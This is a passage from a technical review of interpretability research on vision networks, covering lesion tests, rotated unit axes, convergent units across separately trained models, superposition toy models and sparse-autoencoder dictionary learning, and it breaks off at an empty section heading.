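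Prince and colleagues propose that the modular and distributed accounts are compatible. In their view, learning to tell all images apart shapes every unit in relation to the others, so information about faces is available almost everywhere in the network, but only some units matter for recognising faces. The lesions support this for the network. Whether the brain works the same way depends on how closely these units resemble the brain areas.

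Prince and colleagues report that their units predict responses in the corresponding brain areas well when they fit a small set of positive weights to the units. A later comparison is less favourable. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, a conference abstract, found category-selective units in all the trained networks among 35 models and compared their responses with those of nine brain regions in eight people. The test used 515 photographs:

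| | Between people | Between models and people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation of a region's overall response | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Correlation of the patterns within a region | 0.47 | 0.21 |

The values are medians, and no model matched the agreement between people. The model units also differed systematically from the human brain areas. For example, the human face area responds about equally to human and animal faces, and the human scene area responds less when a scene contains people, but the model units didn't reproduce either pattern.

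Dipani and Ratan Murty also ran lesion tests and found that the selective units were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting responses in the matching brain areas. This weakens the case for drawing conclusions about the brain from lesioned networks, but it doesn't conflict with the recognition deficits that Prince and colleagues found. A unit can be important for recognising dogs in a network without helping to predict brain activity.

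The training task may also affect these units. Lu and Wang (2025), in *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks*, used a similar procedure to compare a ResNet with a ResNet-based version of CLIP. As the title indicates, they attribute a role to language. To isolate that role, such a comparison has to separate the effect of CLIP's captions from the effect of its different training photographs.

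### From damage to function

Hu and colleagues point out that the damage from removing a unit, like the unit's selectivity, doesn't establish what the unit computes. If removing a unit makes the network miss bedrooms, the unit might have been adding evidence for "bedroom" or suppressing "living room", and the loss for bedrooms could be the same in both cases. To tell which it was, a researcher would have to check how the scores for both categories change and follow the unit's connections.

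Redundancy can make an important unit look useless. If two units each output 5 for beds, and the next layer detects a bed whenever their sum exceeds 4, removing either unit doesn't affect detection, but removing both makes the network miss every bed. Leavitt and Morcos cite a study with a similar result. Selectivity seemed unimportant when the researchers removed single units but beneficial when they removed many together.

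Hu and colleagues describe a similar case in the mouse brain. Neurons on both sides of a motor area prepare an upcoming movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover before the movement was due. Either side could evidently maintain the plan and restore the other's activity.

Other parts of a system can also take over from a component that isn't duplicated. In language models, later components partly compensate for a removed one, to a degree that varies with the input. Retraining can let a network compensate even more. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), a network that had lost about 80% of the filters in its most important layers could be retrained to within 4 percentage points of its original accuracy. The intact network may still have used those filters, since the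 recovery shows only that retraining could largely make up for their loss.

Silencing a unit can also exaggerate its importance. Later layers may receive inputs that no photograph would produce and that training didn't prepare them for, so accuracy may fall even if the unit carried nothing they needed. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, which stop singing properly when one brain region is suddenly silenced but recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden loss seems to disrupt other circuits that can produce the song without that region.

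One safeguard is to compare an ablation with an equally large disturbance that doesn't target the same information. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) applied this control to whole blocks of layers in a network that isn't a pure CNN. The damage depended mostly on where the disturbance occurred, and much less on what the ablation removed. For CNN units, the random directions that Zhou and colleagues removed from the same layer are a partial control, since they keep the location fixed but not necessarily the size of the disturbance.

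## Rotated axes and comparisons between separately trained networks

Removing a unit shows whether a network depends on it, but not whether the unit's axis is special. If a layer's code is fully distributed, a random rotation of the unit axes should describe its activations as well as the original axes do. One way to test this is to rotate the axes of a trained network and see what gets worse. Another is to train several networks from different random starting weights and check whether the same units reappear.

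### Rotating before or after the ReLU

A rotation replaces a layer's units with the same number of new axes at right angles to one another, each a weighted combination of the original units. It doesn't change the distances between activation patterns, so a linear probe on the whole layer can do equally well before and after.

Suppose a network has two layers and no ReLU. The first multiplies the image x by the weights W₁, and the second multiplies the result by W₂. If we add a rotation Q to the first layer and its inverse to the second, the two cancel:

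W₂Q⁻¹ · QW₁x = W₂W₁x

The output is the same for every image, so the labels give training no reason to prefer one set of axes to another.

A ReLU between the layers changes this. Take two units with weighted sums a and b, and a rotation that replaces them with 0.6a + 0.8b and −0.8a + 0.6b. These are the results for two images:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original sums | (5, 0) | (3, 1.5) |
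| Original sums after the ReLU | (5, 0) | (3, 1.5) |
| Rotated sums | (3, −4) | (3, −1.5) |
| Rotated sums after the ReLU | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |

Without the ReLU, the inverse rotation turns (3, −4) back into (5, 0) and (3, −1.5) back into (3, 1.5). The ReLU changes both to (3, 0), so no later layer can distinguish the two images.

Rotating the activations after the ReLU, as in the stripes example, does no harm because the next layer's weights can undo the rotation. The unit axes therefore matter when a layer computes its activations, but not when those activations are passed to the next layer.

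Experiments on real networks are consistent with this. For the journal version of Network Dissection, Zhou and colleagues froze the convolutional layers of a scene-trained AlexNet and retrained the fully connected layers from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the ordinary activations and 51.7% with activations randomly rotated after the last pooling step.

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, instead rotated the weighted sums before the ReLU, in a small CNN that classified 92% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They rotated the first layer, froze it and retrained everything above it, then did the same to the second layer, and so on. The later layers couldn't undo the rotations. The error grew with each frozen layer and was about as high as when the frozen layers had random, untrained weights. So training fits a layer's weights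 to the particular axes on which the ReLU acts, though those axes need not stand for anything a person could name.

### Random directions that look meaningful

The view that units are no easier to interpret than random directions came from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues' *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and for a while it was the default. In a network trained on handwritten digits and in AlexNet, they compared the images that most activated a unit with the images that scored highest on a random weighted combination of the layer's units. Judging by eye, they found that the images for random directions had as much in common as the images for units.

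Network Dissection reached the opposite conclusion. Randomly rotating the 256 axes in AlexNet's conv5 reduced the number of concepts that matched an axis by 80%. Zhou and colleagues also rotated the axes part of the way, and the number of matched concepts fell as the rotation increased. They then repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on Places365 and the other on ImageNet. Both lost matched concepts, and the Places network, which started with more, lost more.

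The two studies measured different things. Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the few images that scored highest along each direction and had no labels to check them against. Similar photographs produce similar activations throughout a layer, so the top images for almost any direction will probably resemble one another, and a person can usually find a theme in them. Network Dissection compared each axis with labelled pixels across a whole dataset. The two methods can disagree about the same axis. The top images for one rotated axis consistently showed heads, but that axis overlapped with the full set of labelled heads less than the best head unit did.

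The 80% figure probably exaggerates the difference because it counts only concepts with an IoU above 0.04. If a rotation lowered every score from 0.05 to 0.03, the count would drop to zero even though each score had fallen by only 40%. The comparison is also only with random directions. Fong and Vedaldi's learned combinations of units did better than the best single unit for most concepts, so the unit axes seem much better than random directions but not the best available.

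Batch normalisation weakens the alignment between units and concepts. When Zhou and colleagues added it to AlexNet, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of concepts with a matching unit fell considerably. They suggest that evening out the scale of the activations helps the network rotate its axes during training.

### Units that recur

If the axes were arbitrary, there would be no reason to expect two networks trained separately on the same photographs to share them. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Convergent Learning* with four AlexNets that differed only in their random starting weights. All four had an accuracy between 58.6% and 58.9%.

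The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, so comparing two networks starts with finding which units correspond. Li and colleagues correlated the activations of every unit in one network with those of every unit in the same layer of another, over all the validation images. They then used one algorithm to pair the units one-to-one with the highest total correlation. They also matched each unit separately with the one it correlated with most, even if that one was already matched.

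| Layer | Units with no partner correlated above 0.5 |
| --- | --- |
| conv1 | 17% |
| conv2 | 37% |
| conv3 | 63% |
| conv4 | 92% |
| conv5 | 75% |

Some units had nearly perfect counterparts in the other network, while the worst-matched units in conv1 had correlations of only about 0.3. Matching by mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, gave mostly the same pairs.

A unit without a partner may still have an equivalent in the other network that is spread over several units. One network might use six units to represent variation among faces, for instance, and the other five. To look for such groups, Li and colleagues predicted each unit's activation y from a weighted sum of the other network's activations xᵢ, choosing the weights wᵢ that minimise

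Σ (y − Σ wᵢxᵢ)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

The outer sum in the first term runs over images and positions. The second term penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero, so the prediction uses fewer units when λ is larger.

In conv2, predictions that used an average of 2.5 units were nearly as accurate as predictions that could use the whole layer (an error of 0.39 against 0.37). In conv1, the chosen setting used an average of 4.7 units and had an error of 0.24, against 0.17 when predictions could use the whole layer. The error was about 0.5 in both layers when the penalty was strongest.

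Li and colleagues interpret a unit that matches a single unit in another network as a sign of a local code, and a unit that a few of the other network's units can predict as a sign of a "slightly distributed" code. A fully distributed code would have required nearly all the units for each prediction. They conclude that the first two layers mix local and slightly distributed codes.

This sense of "local" differs from the one used in most of the debate, because a unit that responded to both cat faces and car fronts would count as local if every network learned the same mixture. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) distinguish the claim that an axis recurs across systems from the claim that it matches an interpretable feature. Researchers can test the first without knowing what the axis means, but they need labels to test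 the second.

For conv3 to conv5, the error was between 0.43 and 0.48 even with all the units available, which is little better than making no prediction. Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether the networks really differed that much or the fitting procedure had failed.

A later finding may explain part of it, since Li and colleagues compared activations after the ReLU. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment with several networks similar to AlexNet, in which linear predictions from one network to another worked well before each ReLU and much less well after it. The networks became less similar at every ReLU and more similar again at the next weighted sum, a pattern the researchers call "zippering".

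### Soft matching

One-to-one matching requires layers of equal size. Letting units share partners removes that restriction but can give misleading scores. Suppose network X has a cat unit and a dog unit, Y has a car unit and a tree unit, and Z has all four. Every unit in X and Y has a perfect partner in Z, so X and Y both score as identical to Z, even though X and Y have no units in common.

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, solved this by letting units match in fractions:

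distance = √( min Σ Pᵢⱼ · ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² )

Here xᵢ is the list of unit i's activations over the test images, yⱼ is the same for unit j of the other network, and Pᵢⱼ is the amount of unit i matched to unit j. The minimum is over all P in which each network's units have equal shares of a total of 1. Replacing the squared distance with the correlation and taking the maximum instead gives a similarity score. If the layers have the same number of units, this score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one matching.

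In the example, each unit in X has a share of 1/2 and each unit in Z has a share of 1/4. Only half of the share of the cat unit in X can therefore go to the cat unit in Z, and the rest has to go to units that don't correlate with it. The same is true of the dog unit, so the similarity of X and Z is 0.5.

Khosla and Williams then took pairs of trained CNNs, gradually rotated the axes of one, and recalculated the score at each step. The score fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both an early and a late layer of two ResNet20s trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. If the axes were arbitrary, it would have stayed the same. The score also fell with rotation when they compared a ResNet20 with a VGG16, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100. The test needs no labels, so it includes units that nobody can name.

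### How much do networks agree?

Khosla and Williams describe the axes of different networks as similar but not identical. Brown and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion with a related measure, the total covariance between units under the best one-to-one matching. They trained pairs of ResNet20s of increasing width, up to 32 times the normal number of units. Agreement hardly changed with width, although it should have risen towards its maximum if wide networks converged on one set of units. Trained pairs agreed less than untrained pairs for all but the narrowest networks.

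These results are compatible because they use different baselines. Khosla and Williams show that two trained networks match better on their own axes than after a rotation. Brown and colleagues show that the match is far from perfect and no better than between untrained networks. High agreement between untrained networks may not reflect shared features, since random filters may respond mostly to broad properties such as brightness, which would make their activations alike.

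Brown and colleagues also dispute an indirect argument that separately trained networks share units. If researchers reorder one network's units to match another's and then average the two sets of weights, the averaged network can work surprisingly well, especially if it is wide. But Brown and colleagues found that averaging also did less harm in wider networks when they left the units in their original order, and even when they averaged a trained network with a random one. Wide networks seem to tolerate this kind of disturbance whether or not their units correspond.

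Brown and colleagues copied the first blocks of layers from a trained ConvNeXt, a newer CNN, into a second network, froze them, and trained the rest from new random weights. Sharing two blocks was enough to make the two networks' later units match much better. A vision transformer gave a similar result. There may therefore be several good sets of axes for the later layers, and the early layers may help determine which one a network learns.

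A rotation test can also find an effect that is small but very consistent. When De Varda and colleagues tested 12 language models, the average correlation between matched units was 0.27 on the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, and the difference had the same sign in all 12 pairs they compared. The models' own axes also did much worse than the best rotation the researchers could find, so they call the axes "partially canonical". These figures don't measure the size of the effect in CNNs, but they show why a test needs to compare a network's own axes with both a random rotation and the best one.

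### Shared axes in brains

Most methods for comparing CNNs with brains ignore single units. They either fit a weighted sum of a network's units to each brain response or compare the distances between activation patterns. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, a conference abstract by Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), reports that the axes are consistent between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. According to de Varda and colleagues, a 2026 publication by Khosla and others confirms that vision and hearing networks and the sensory areas of the cortex match one another better on their own axes than after rotation.

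The choice of measure can change which model looks most like the brain. Khosla and Williams compared two CNNs and two networks with transformer layters against brain scans of four people, who had each viewed 1,000 photographs three times. The brain has three main visual pathways, and the ventral one is associated with recognising objects. Comparisons using weighted sums of units gave similar rankings throughout and did not clearly distinguish between architectures or pathways. Under soft matching, the CNNs fitted the ventral pathway better than the other two networks did, and all four networks fitted that pathway better than the other pathways.

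That is closer to what neuroscientists expected, but it isn't a match between single units and single neurons. The scans measure voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain a very large number of neurons. An axis that recurs at this scale could reflect how the cortex groups similar neurons.

### What makes the unit axes special

The ReLU is the most obvious possible cause. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) tested the role of such functions by replacing the standard kind, which acts on each unit separately, with functions that act along other directions. He trained small networks with these functions to compress and reconstruct images from CIFAR and the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST. One network had 24 units and 48 such directions.

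To see where the activation patterns lay, Bird swept a narrow cone through the planes defined by pairs of special directions and recorded the share of patterns inside it at each angle. After training, the patterns clustered around the special directions or their opposites and showed no preference for the unit axes. They had not clustered this way before training. In these networks, then, units normally appear special only because the activation function acts on them.

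That is good causal evidence, though only from very small networks. It is also evidence about where activations lie, and a cluster along an axis need not correspond to a concept.

It is less clear whether using the usual axes helps a network do its task. Khosla and colleagues report several advantages of the axes that brains and CNNs use, including fewer active neurons, less wiring to later stages, and better generalisation under biologically realistic constraints. A related abstract, *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (Srivastava, Williams and colleagues, 2025), describes a more direct experiment. The researchers trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10, 100 based on AlexNet and 80 on a smaller CNN. They trained each network to classify the images and also to either maximise or minimise the soft-matching similarity between one of its layers and the same layer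 of an already trained reference network.

For every layer, the networks trained towards the reference were significantly more accurate than those trained away from it, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the special axes improve performance in networks whose activation functions favour particular axes.

But the reference network contains more than a choice of axes. Its activations already separate the categories, so networks trained to imitate them copy a good solution, while networks trained to avoid them may also avoid useful information. The first group would therefore have an advantage whatever axes it used, particularly as training lasted only 20 passes through the data. A stronger test would also train networks towards a rotated copy of the reference, which contains the same information on different axes. If the axes themselves matter, those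 networks should do worse than networks trained towards the original.

### Contravariance

Yamins and Nayebi offer a mathematical explanation of why separately trained networks might arrive at the same axes. Their theory formalises what they call contravariance, the idea that a harder task has fewer possible solutions, which must therefore be more alike.

Two separately trained networks can be weakly or strongly aligned. In weak alignment, a linear map plus a constant turns one network's weighted sums into the other's. In strong alignment, each unit in one network equals a unit in the other, apart from its scale. A rotation preserves weak alignment but destroys strong alignment.

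Their first theorem is that if two networks are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers, every unit that one network uses must have its own counterpart in the other. A network uses a unit if some images put the unit's weighted sum above zero, others put it below, and the next layer gives the unit a non-zero weight.

The proof for ReLUs depends on bends in their output. As an image gradually changes and a unit's weighted sum passes through zero, the unit's output switches from flat to rising, which puts a bend in the next layer's sums. A linear map can stretch or rotate those sums, but it can't remove a bend or move it to a different image. In the earlier two-unit example, the original first unit bends where a = 0 and the rotated one bends where 0.6a + 0.8b = 0. If the two networks' next layers are still linear maps of each other, their bends must occur at the same places, so their units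 must correspond.

The difficulty of the task determines how many units this covers:

share of matched units ≥ m / d

Here d is the number of units in the layer, and m is the fewest units a network of that architecture can use and still do the task to the required standard. If a task needs at least 200 units in a layer of 256, at least 78% of the layer's units must match. In a layer 32 times as wide, the same minimum of 200 guarantees a match for only 2.4% of units. This could be one reason Brown and colleagues saw no more agreement in wider networks.

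A second theorem shows that if two networks are weakly aligned in the last layer and have no redundant units, strong alignment spreads backwards through the earlier layers, except for a vanishingly small set of possible weights. Yamins and Nayebi also prove approximate versions of both theorems, in which many units must be nearly the same even when there are small mismatches. They conclude that similar representations in brains and artificial networks are probably inevitable for minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks.

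The proofs don't establish that ordinary CNNs meet these conditions, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. Nanda and colleagues' success with random subsets of units suggests a lot of redundancy. In Li and colleagues' AlexNets, 92% of conv4 units had no partner with a correlation above 0.5, although the networks were almost equally accurate. The vanishingly small set of exceptions is reassuring only if training doesn't tend to produce networks in that set. Yamins and Nayebi themselves name redundancy and the effects of training as the main things to check.

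Even if the conditions held, the theorems would show only that networks share axes. Two networks could share a complete set of polysemantic units.

### Rosetta Neurons

In 2023, Amil Dravid and others searched a varied collection of vision models for units with similar activation patterns, which they named Rosetta Neurons. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues studied how the number of such units changes as models grow in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026). They tracked growth only in transformers, so the results aren't direct evidence about CNNs.

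They counted two units in different models as a match if each was the unit in its model that correlated most strongly with the other. For vision, they paired models that generate images with models that analyse them. The generator produced 50,000 images spread evenly over the ImageNet categories, and the other model then processed them. The vision models had about 80 million to 5 billion parameters and about 40,000 to 600,000 of the units under study.

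The number of matched units R grew with the total number of units N according to a power law:

R = c · N^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

With ten times as many units, a model would have 3.2 to 5 times as many matches, so the share of units with a match would fall to between a third and a half of what it was. Language models of up to 30 billion parameters gave exponents in the same range. Untrained models had very few matches and no such trend, so the growth isn't simply a result of having more units to choose from.

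Matched units also became more selective. For each size of the OpenCLIP model, Dravid and colleagues took 500 matched units and 500 others, and asked another AI model, GPT-5.4, whether the 20 images that most activated each unit showed a single coherent feature. As OpenCLIP grew, the share of units with a single feature rose among the matched units and fell among the rest. To explain this, the researchers propose that a larger model can dedicate single units to more of its important features, while the remaining units mix features in ways that differ from model to model.

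Like any ranking of photographs, the top 20 images are a weak test of selectivity, and Dravid and colleagues treat the scores as relative trends. If the same pattern holds in CNNs, though, whether units are meaningful would depend on which units in a layer a researcher examines. Units chosen because they recur would be mostly clean, while units chosen at random would be mostly mixed.

### Shared dimensions without shared units

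Two networks can represent the same things even if no unit in one matches a unit in the other. If network B's activations are a rotation of network A's activations after the ReLU, every direction in A has an exact equivalent in B, but a single unit in A may correspond to a combination of hundreds of units in B.

Researchers studying "universal dimensions" look for this looser kind of agreement. They measure how well weighted sums of units in other networks can reproduce a direction in one network. A direction that many networks can reproduce counts as universal, whether or not it lines up with a unit in any of them. Rotating a network's axes doesn't change the result, so the method can help identify what networks have in common but can't settle whether their codes are localist or distributed.

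The two kinds of comparison can therefore give very different impressions of the same networks. In the 2025 experiment that Yamins and Nayebi describe, networks similar to AlexNet shared nearly all their directions before each ReLU. In Li and colleagues' AlexNets, most units in the middle layers had no close match in another network. A network's directions may be largely predictable from its task and training images even where its individual units are not.

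## Superposition and the search for features spread over many units

The superposition hypothesis is one possible explanation for why two networks can share directions without sharing units. Under this hypothesis, a layer represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. Each unit then responds to several features, even though each feature has its own direction.

Olah and colleagues used this idea in 2020 to explain why InceptionV1 spreads its car feature over units that mainly detect dogs. They couldn't check it fully, because nobody has a complete list of the features in a real CNN. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues avoided this problem by training very small networks on features they had made up.

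### A network with a bottleneck

The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. In an image network, one number might stand for a curve and another for a floppy ear. Each is zero with probability S (the sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the n numbers into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to restore them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

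Column i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i in the m-dimensional layer. To read the feature back, the network takes the dot product of h with the same direction, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. Training minimises

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i adds to the loss. In a classifier, a feature that helps separate many categories would have high importance.

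Without the final ReLU, storing more than m features never improves the network's performance, so it stores only the most important ones. With the ReLU, it does the same if every feature is always active, but as the features become sparser, it learns to store more of them.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained the network to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. The last column follows from the sparsity:

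| Sparsity | What the network stores | Inputs with two or more active features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | the two most important features, at right angles | 100% |
| 80% | the four most important, as two pairs of opposite directions | 26% |
| 90% | all five, as a pentagon | 8% |

In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others 144 degrees apart. If each direction has length 1, the dot product of two neighbours is cos 72° = 0.31, and that of two non-neighbours is cos 144° = −0.81. These overlaps are the interference between features. With no bias, this is what the network reads back when the active features have the value 1:

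| Active features | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, the ReLU sets the two values of −0.81 to zero, leaving two small errors of 0.31. A slightly negative bias reduces these errors, and training lengthens the directions a little to compensate.

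If the features are equally important and we activate each one alone in turn, the pentagon's squared errors add up to 0.95. The total would be 3 if the network stored two features perfectly and ignored the other three. Without the ReLU, the pentagon's total would be 7.5, so a purely linear network does better by storing only two features.

The pentagon fails when features 1 and 3 are active together, because the strongest reading is then for feature 2, which is absent. This is a ghost item of the kind Földiák described, and the network can tolerate it only because such combinations are rare.

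Elhage and colleagues also calculated how much of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. A feature that shares its dimension with no other feature scores 1, a feature in an opposite pair scores 1/2, and one in the pentagon scores 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 2/5. When they trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the scores clustered at a few such fractions, each matching a regular shape such as a triangle or a tetrahedron. They suspect that this regularity is partly specific to the toy model.

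Interference is much milder in a layer of realistic size. According to Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, the largest overlap among n directions of length 1 in d dimensions is at least

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

For 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, this lower limit is only 0.04. They also prove how many features can be active at once before the ReLU network misidentifies them. For well-chosen directions, this number is on the order of √d if every combination must be identified correctly, and d / log n if a random combination must be identified correctly with high probability. Ignoring constant factors, these are about 23 and 62 features in this example. The proofs assume that each feature is either on or off.

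### When a feature gets a dimension to itself

The roles of sparsity and importance are easiest to see with two features and one dimension. The network can store only feature 1, or store both features in opposite directions. Each feature is active in a fraction p = 1 − S of inputs.

If the network ignores feature 2, the best it can do is to output the feature's average every time, and the loss is I₂(p/3 − p²/4). If the features share the dimension, errors occur only when both are active. Each reading is then too low by the smaller of the two values, so the average loss is (I₁ + I₂)p²/6. Sharing therefore beats ignoring feature 2 when

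p < 4I₂ / (2I₁ + 5I₂)

For equally important features, this means each is active less than 57% of the time. If feature 2 is only a tenth as important as feature 1, the limit falls to 16%. The best arrangement changes abruptly at the limit, and Elhage and colleagues found similarly sharp boundaries when they trained networks across a range of sparsities and importances.

In experiments where some features were made to occur together, training tends to put features that often appear together at right angles to each other, and features that rarely do in opposite directions. If two features always appear together and there is room for only one, the network stores their sum. Fur and ears might merge into a single direction this way, and an observer could not separate them.

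The results so far concern dimensions and leave open what single units do. The compressed layer has no ReLU of its own, so rotating its axes changes nothing. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU there and trained networks with ten features and five units. When features were dense, each unit stood for one feature. As features became sparser, units took on more of them, and at some settings the same network had some units that stood for one feature and others that stood for several.

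The added ReLU was not useful in that network, and training tended to produce solutions that worked around it. Another network had to compute the absolute value of each feature, which requires a ReLU. Elhage and colleagues report that networks can do at least this simple computation in superposition.

The theory therefore predicts that important, frequent features will get their own units in layers whose ReLU favours the unit axes, and that rare features that seldom appear together will share units. Dogs and cars fit the second description. A stricter test on a CNN is hard because researchers would need to know the features and their importance in advance. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over from their models to real networks.

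### Mixed units without a shortage of units

Superposition makes mixed units unavoidable, but a mixed unit is weak evidence for superposition, because such units can arise in other ways.

The features may not line up with the units. Suppose a layer has two units and two features. A cat produces the activations (2, 1) and a car produces (1, 2), so both units respond to both. But (2 × unit 1 − unit 2) / 3 equals 1 for the cat and 0 for the car, and swapping the units in the formula gives 0 for the cat and 1 for the car. This isn't superposition, because the layer has as many units as features and the features don't interfere with each other. Batch normalisation may have a similar effect, since Zhou and colleagues found that it reduced the match between units and concepts in AlexNet without reducing accuracy.

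Units can also become mixed by accident. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that the random starting weights can put a unit close to several concepts, leaving it mixed even though the network has enough capacity. Suppose each of 100 features settles on one of 1,000 units at random. There are 4,950 pairs of features, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a unit, so about five pairs would share one while more than 900 units stayed free. According to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Lecomte and colleagues also link such accidents to noise inside the network and to training penalties that favour sparse activity.

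Dropout is another possible cause, since it encourages a network to copy features to several units, some of which may already serve other features.

A unit that seems to respond to several concepts may be responding to only one thing. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) raises this problem for language models, where a unit may be responding to one word with several meanings. In a CNN, the unit could be responding to a visual property that the observer has overlooked, which is why the resemblance between cat eyes and headlights mattered for unit 55 of InceptionV1.

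These explanations differ in what should happen when a layer gets wider. Adding units should relieve a shortage of units but wouldn't necessarily correct a rotation. Network Dissection's wider AlexNet had detectors for many more concepts, which fits a shortage, though the researchers also changed other parts of the network. The accidental account also predicts fewer collisions in a wider layer, so widening a layer can't by itself distinguish that account from superposition.

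### Sparse autoencoders and matrix factorisation

If a CNN stores features in overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find those directions without labels. One method, dictionary learning, expresses each pattern of activations as a combination of a few directions from a learned list, called the dictionary.

The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to study. For an activation pattern a, it computes

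z = ReLU(Vₑa + b)

a′ = Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

where Vₑ holds the autoencoder's input weights, dᵢ is a learned direction, and zᵢ is how strongly the pattern uses it. There are usually more directions than units. Training minimises

‖a − a′‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second rewards using few directions and small values, and λ sets the balance.

CRAFT, a method that Fel and others introduced in 2023, uses non-negative matrix factorisation instead. It records a layer's activations for many image crops in a matrix A, with one row per crop and one column per unit, and looks for two smaller matrices that minimise

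‖A − UVᵀ‖², with no negative numbers in U or V

Each column of V is a direction, and each row of U gives how much of each direction is in one crop. The researcher chooses the number of directions.

The cat and car example shows what each method rewards. A picture with both a cat and a car produces (3, 3), the sum of (2, 1) and (1, 2). Three dictionaries can reproduce all three pictures exactly. With directions of length 1, these are the sums Σ|zᵢ| that the SAE tries to keep small:

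| Picture | Activations | Unit axes | Cat and car directions | Those two plus a "both" direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cat | (2, 1) | 3 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| car | (1, 2) | 3 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| cat and car | (3, 3) | 6 | 4.47 | 4.24 |

The SAE's penalty favours the cat and car directions over the unit axes, but the matrix factorisation favours neither, because both dictionaries are exact and contain no negative numbers.

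The last column shows a weakness of the penalty. If there is room for a third direction, adding one for "cat and car" lowers the total further, although the layer was built from only two features. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) gives a general theory of such mixed directions, attributing them to how often features occur together, whether or not they are correlated. For example, two independent features that are each present in 90% of images occur together in 81%. The theory implies that small dictionaries can also produce mixed directions.

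### The missing curves of InceptionV1

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on five early layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many directions as units. She used 5 billion activation patterns from ImageNet photographs and over-represented strong activations, because most positions in a photograph show background and produce little activity. She interpreted directions by looking at synthesised images and at photographs from ten levels of activation.

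Gorton looked for the curves that the units in mixed3b miss by repeating Cammarata and colleagues' test with drawn curves. Some of the learned directions closely matched the known curve units, and others responded to curves at orientations that no unit prefers.

She also found directions that split up mixed units. These are three of her examples:

| Unit | What the unit responds to | What the SAE separates |
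| --- | --- | --- |
| conv2d1, unit 44 | nothing that earlier researchers could classify | brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrast, complex Gabor patterns |
| mixed3b, unit 376 | boundaries, preferably with fur on one side | a general boundary direction and one for boundaries with fur |
| mixed3b, unit 359 | curves at two very different orientations | one direction for each curve, and a third for both |

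Gorton suspected that the third direction for unit 359 was a failure of the SAE. She trained two more SAEs with a larger λ, and the strongest response of the "both" direction fell while those of the single-curve directions rose. This supports her suspicion, but it also means the result depends on λ, which the researcher chooses.

These results make it likely that at least some mixed units in InceptionV1 help represent simpler features. Gorton presents the results as examples, not as a systematic survey of the layers, and did not test whether the network's outputs depend on the new directions.

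The missing curves can also be explained without hidden detectors. A curve whose orientation falls between those preferred by two units activates both, so a weighted sum of their responses can peak at that orientation. The same is true of any code that represents a continuous quantity with overlapping responses. A larger dictionary might divide the circle of orientations more finely, and there may be no true number of curve features.

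*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons that features share dimensions. Some features rarely occur together and share dimensions only to save space. Others share them because they are related, like the days of the week. The arrangement of these related features carries information that a list of separate directions discards. Cars and dogs seem to belong to the first group, and curve orientations to the second.

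### Features spread across branches

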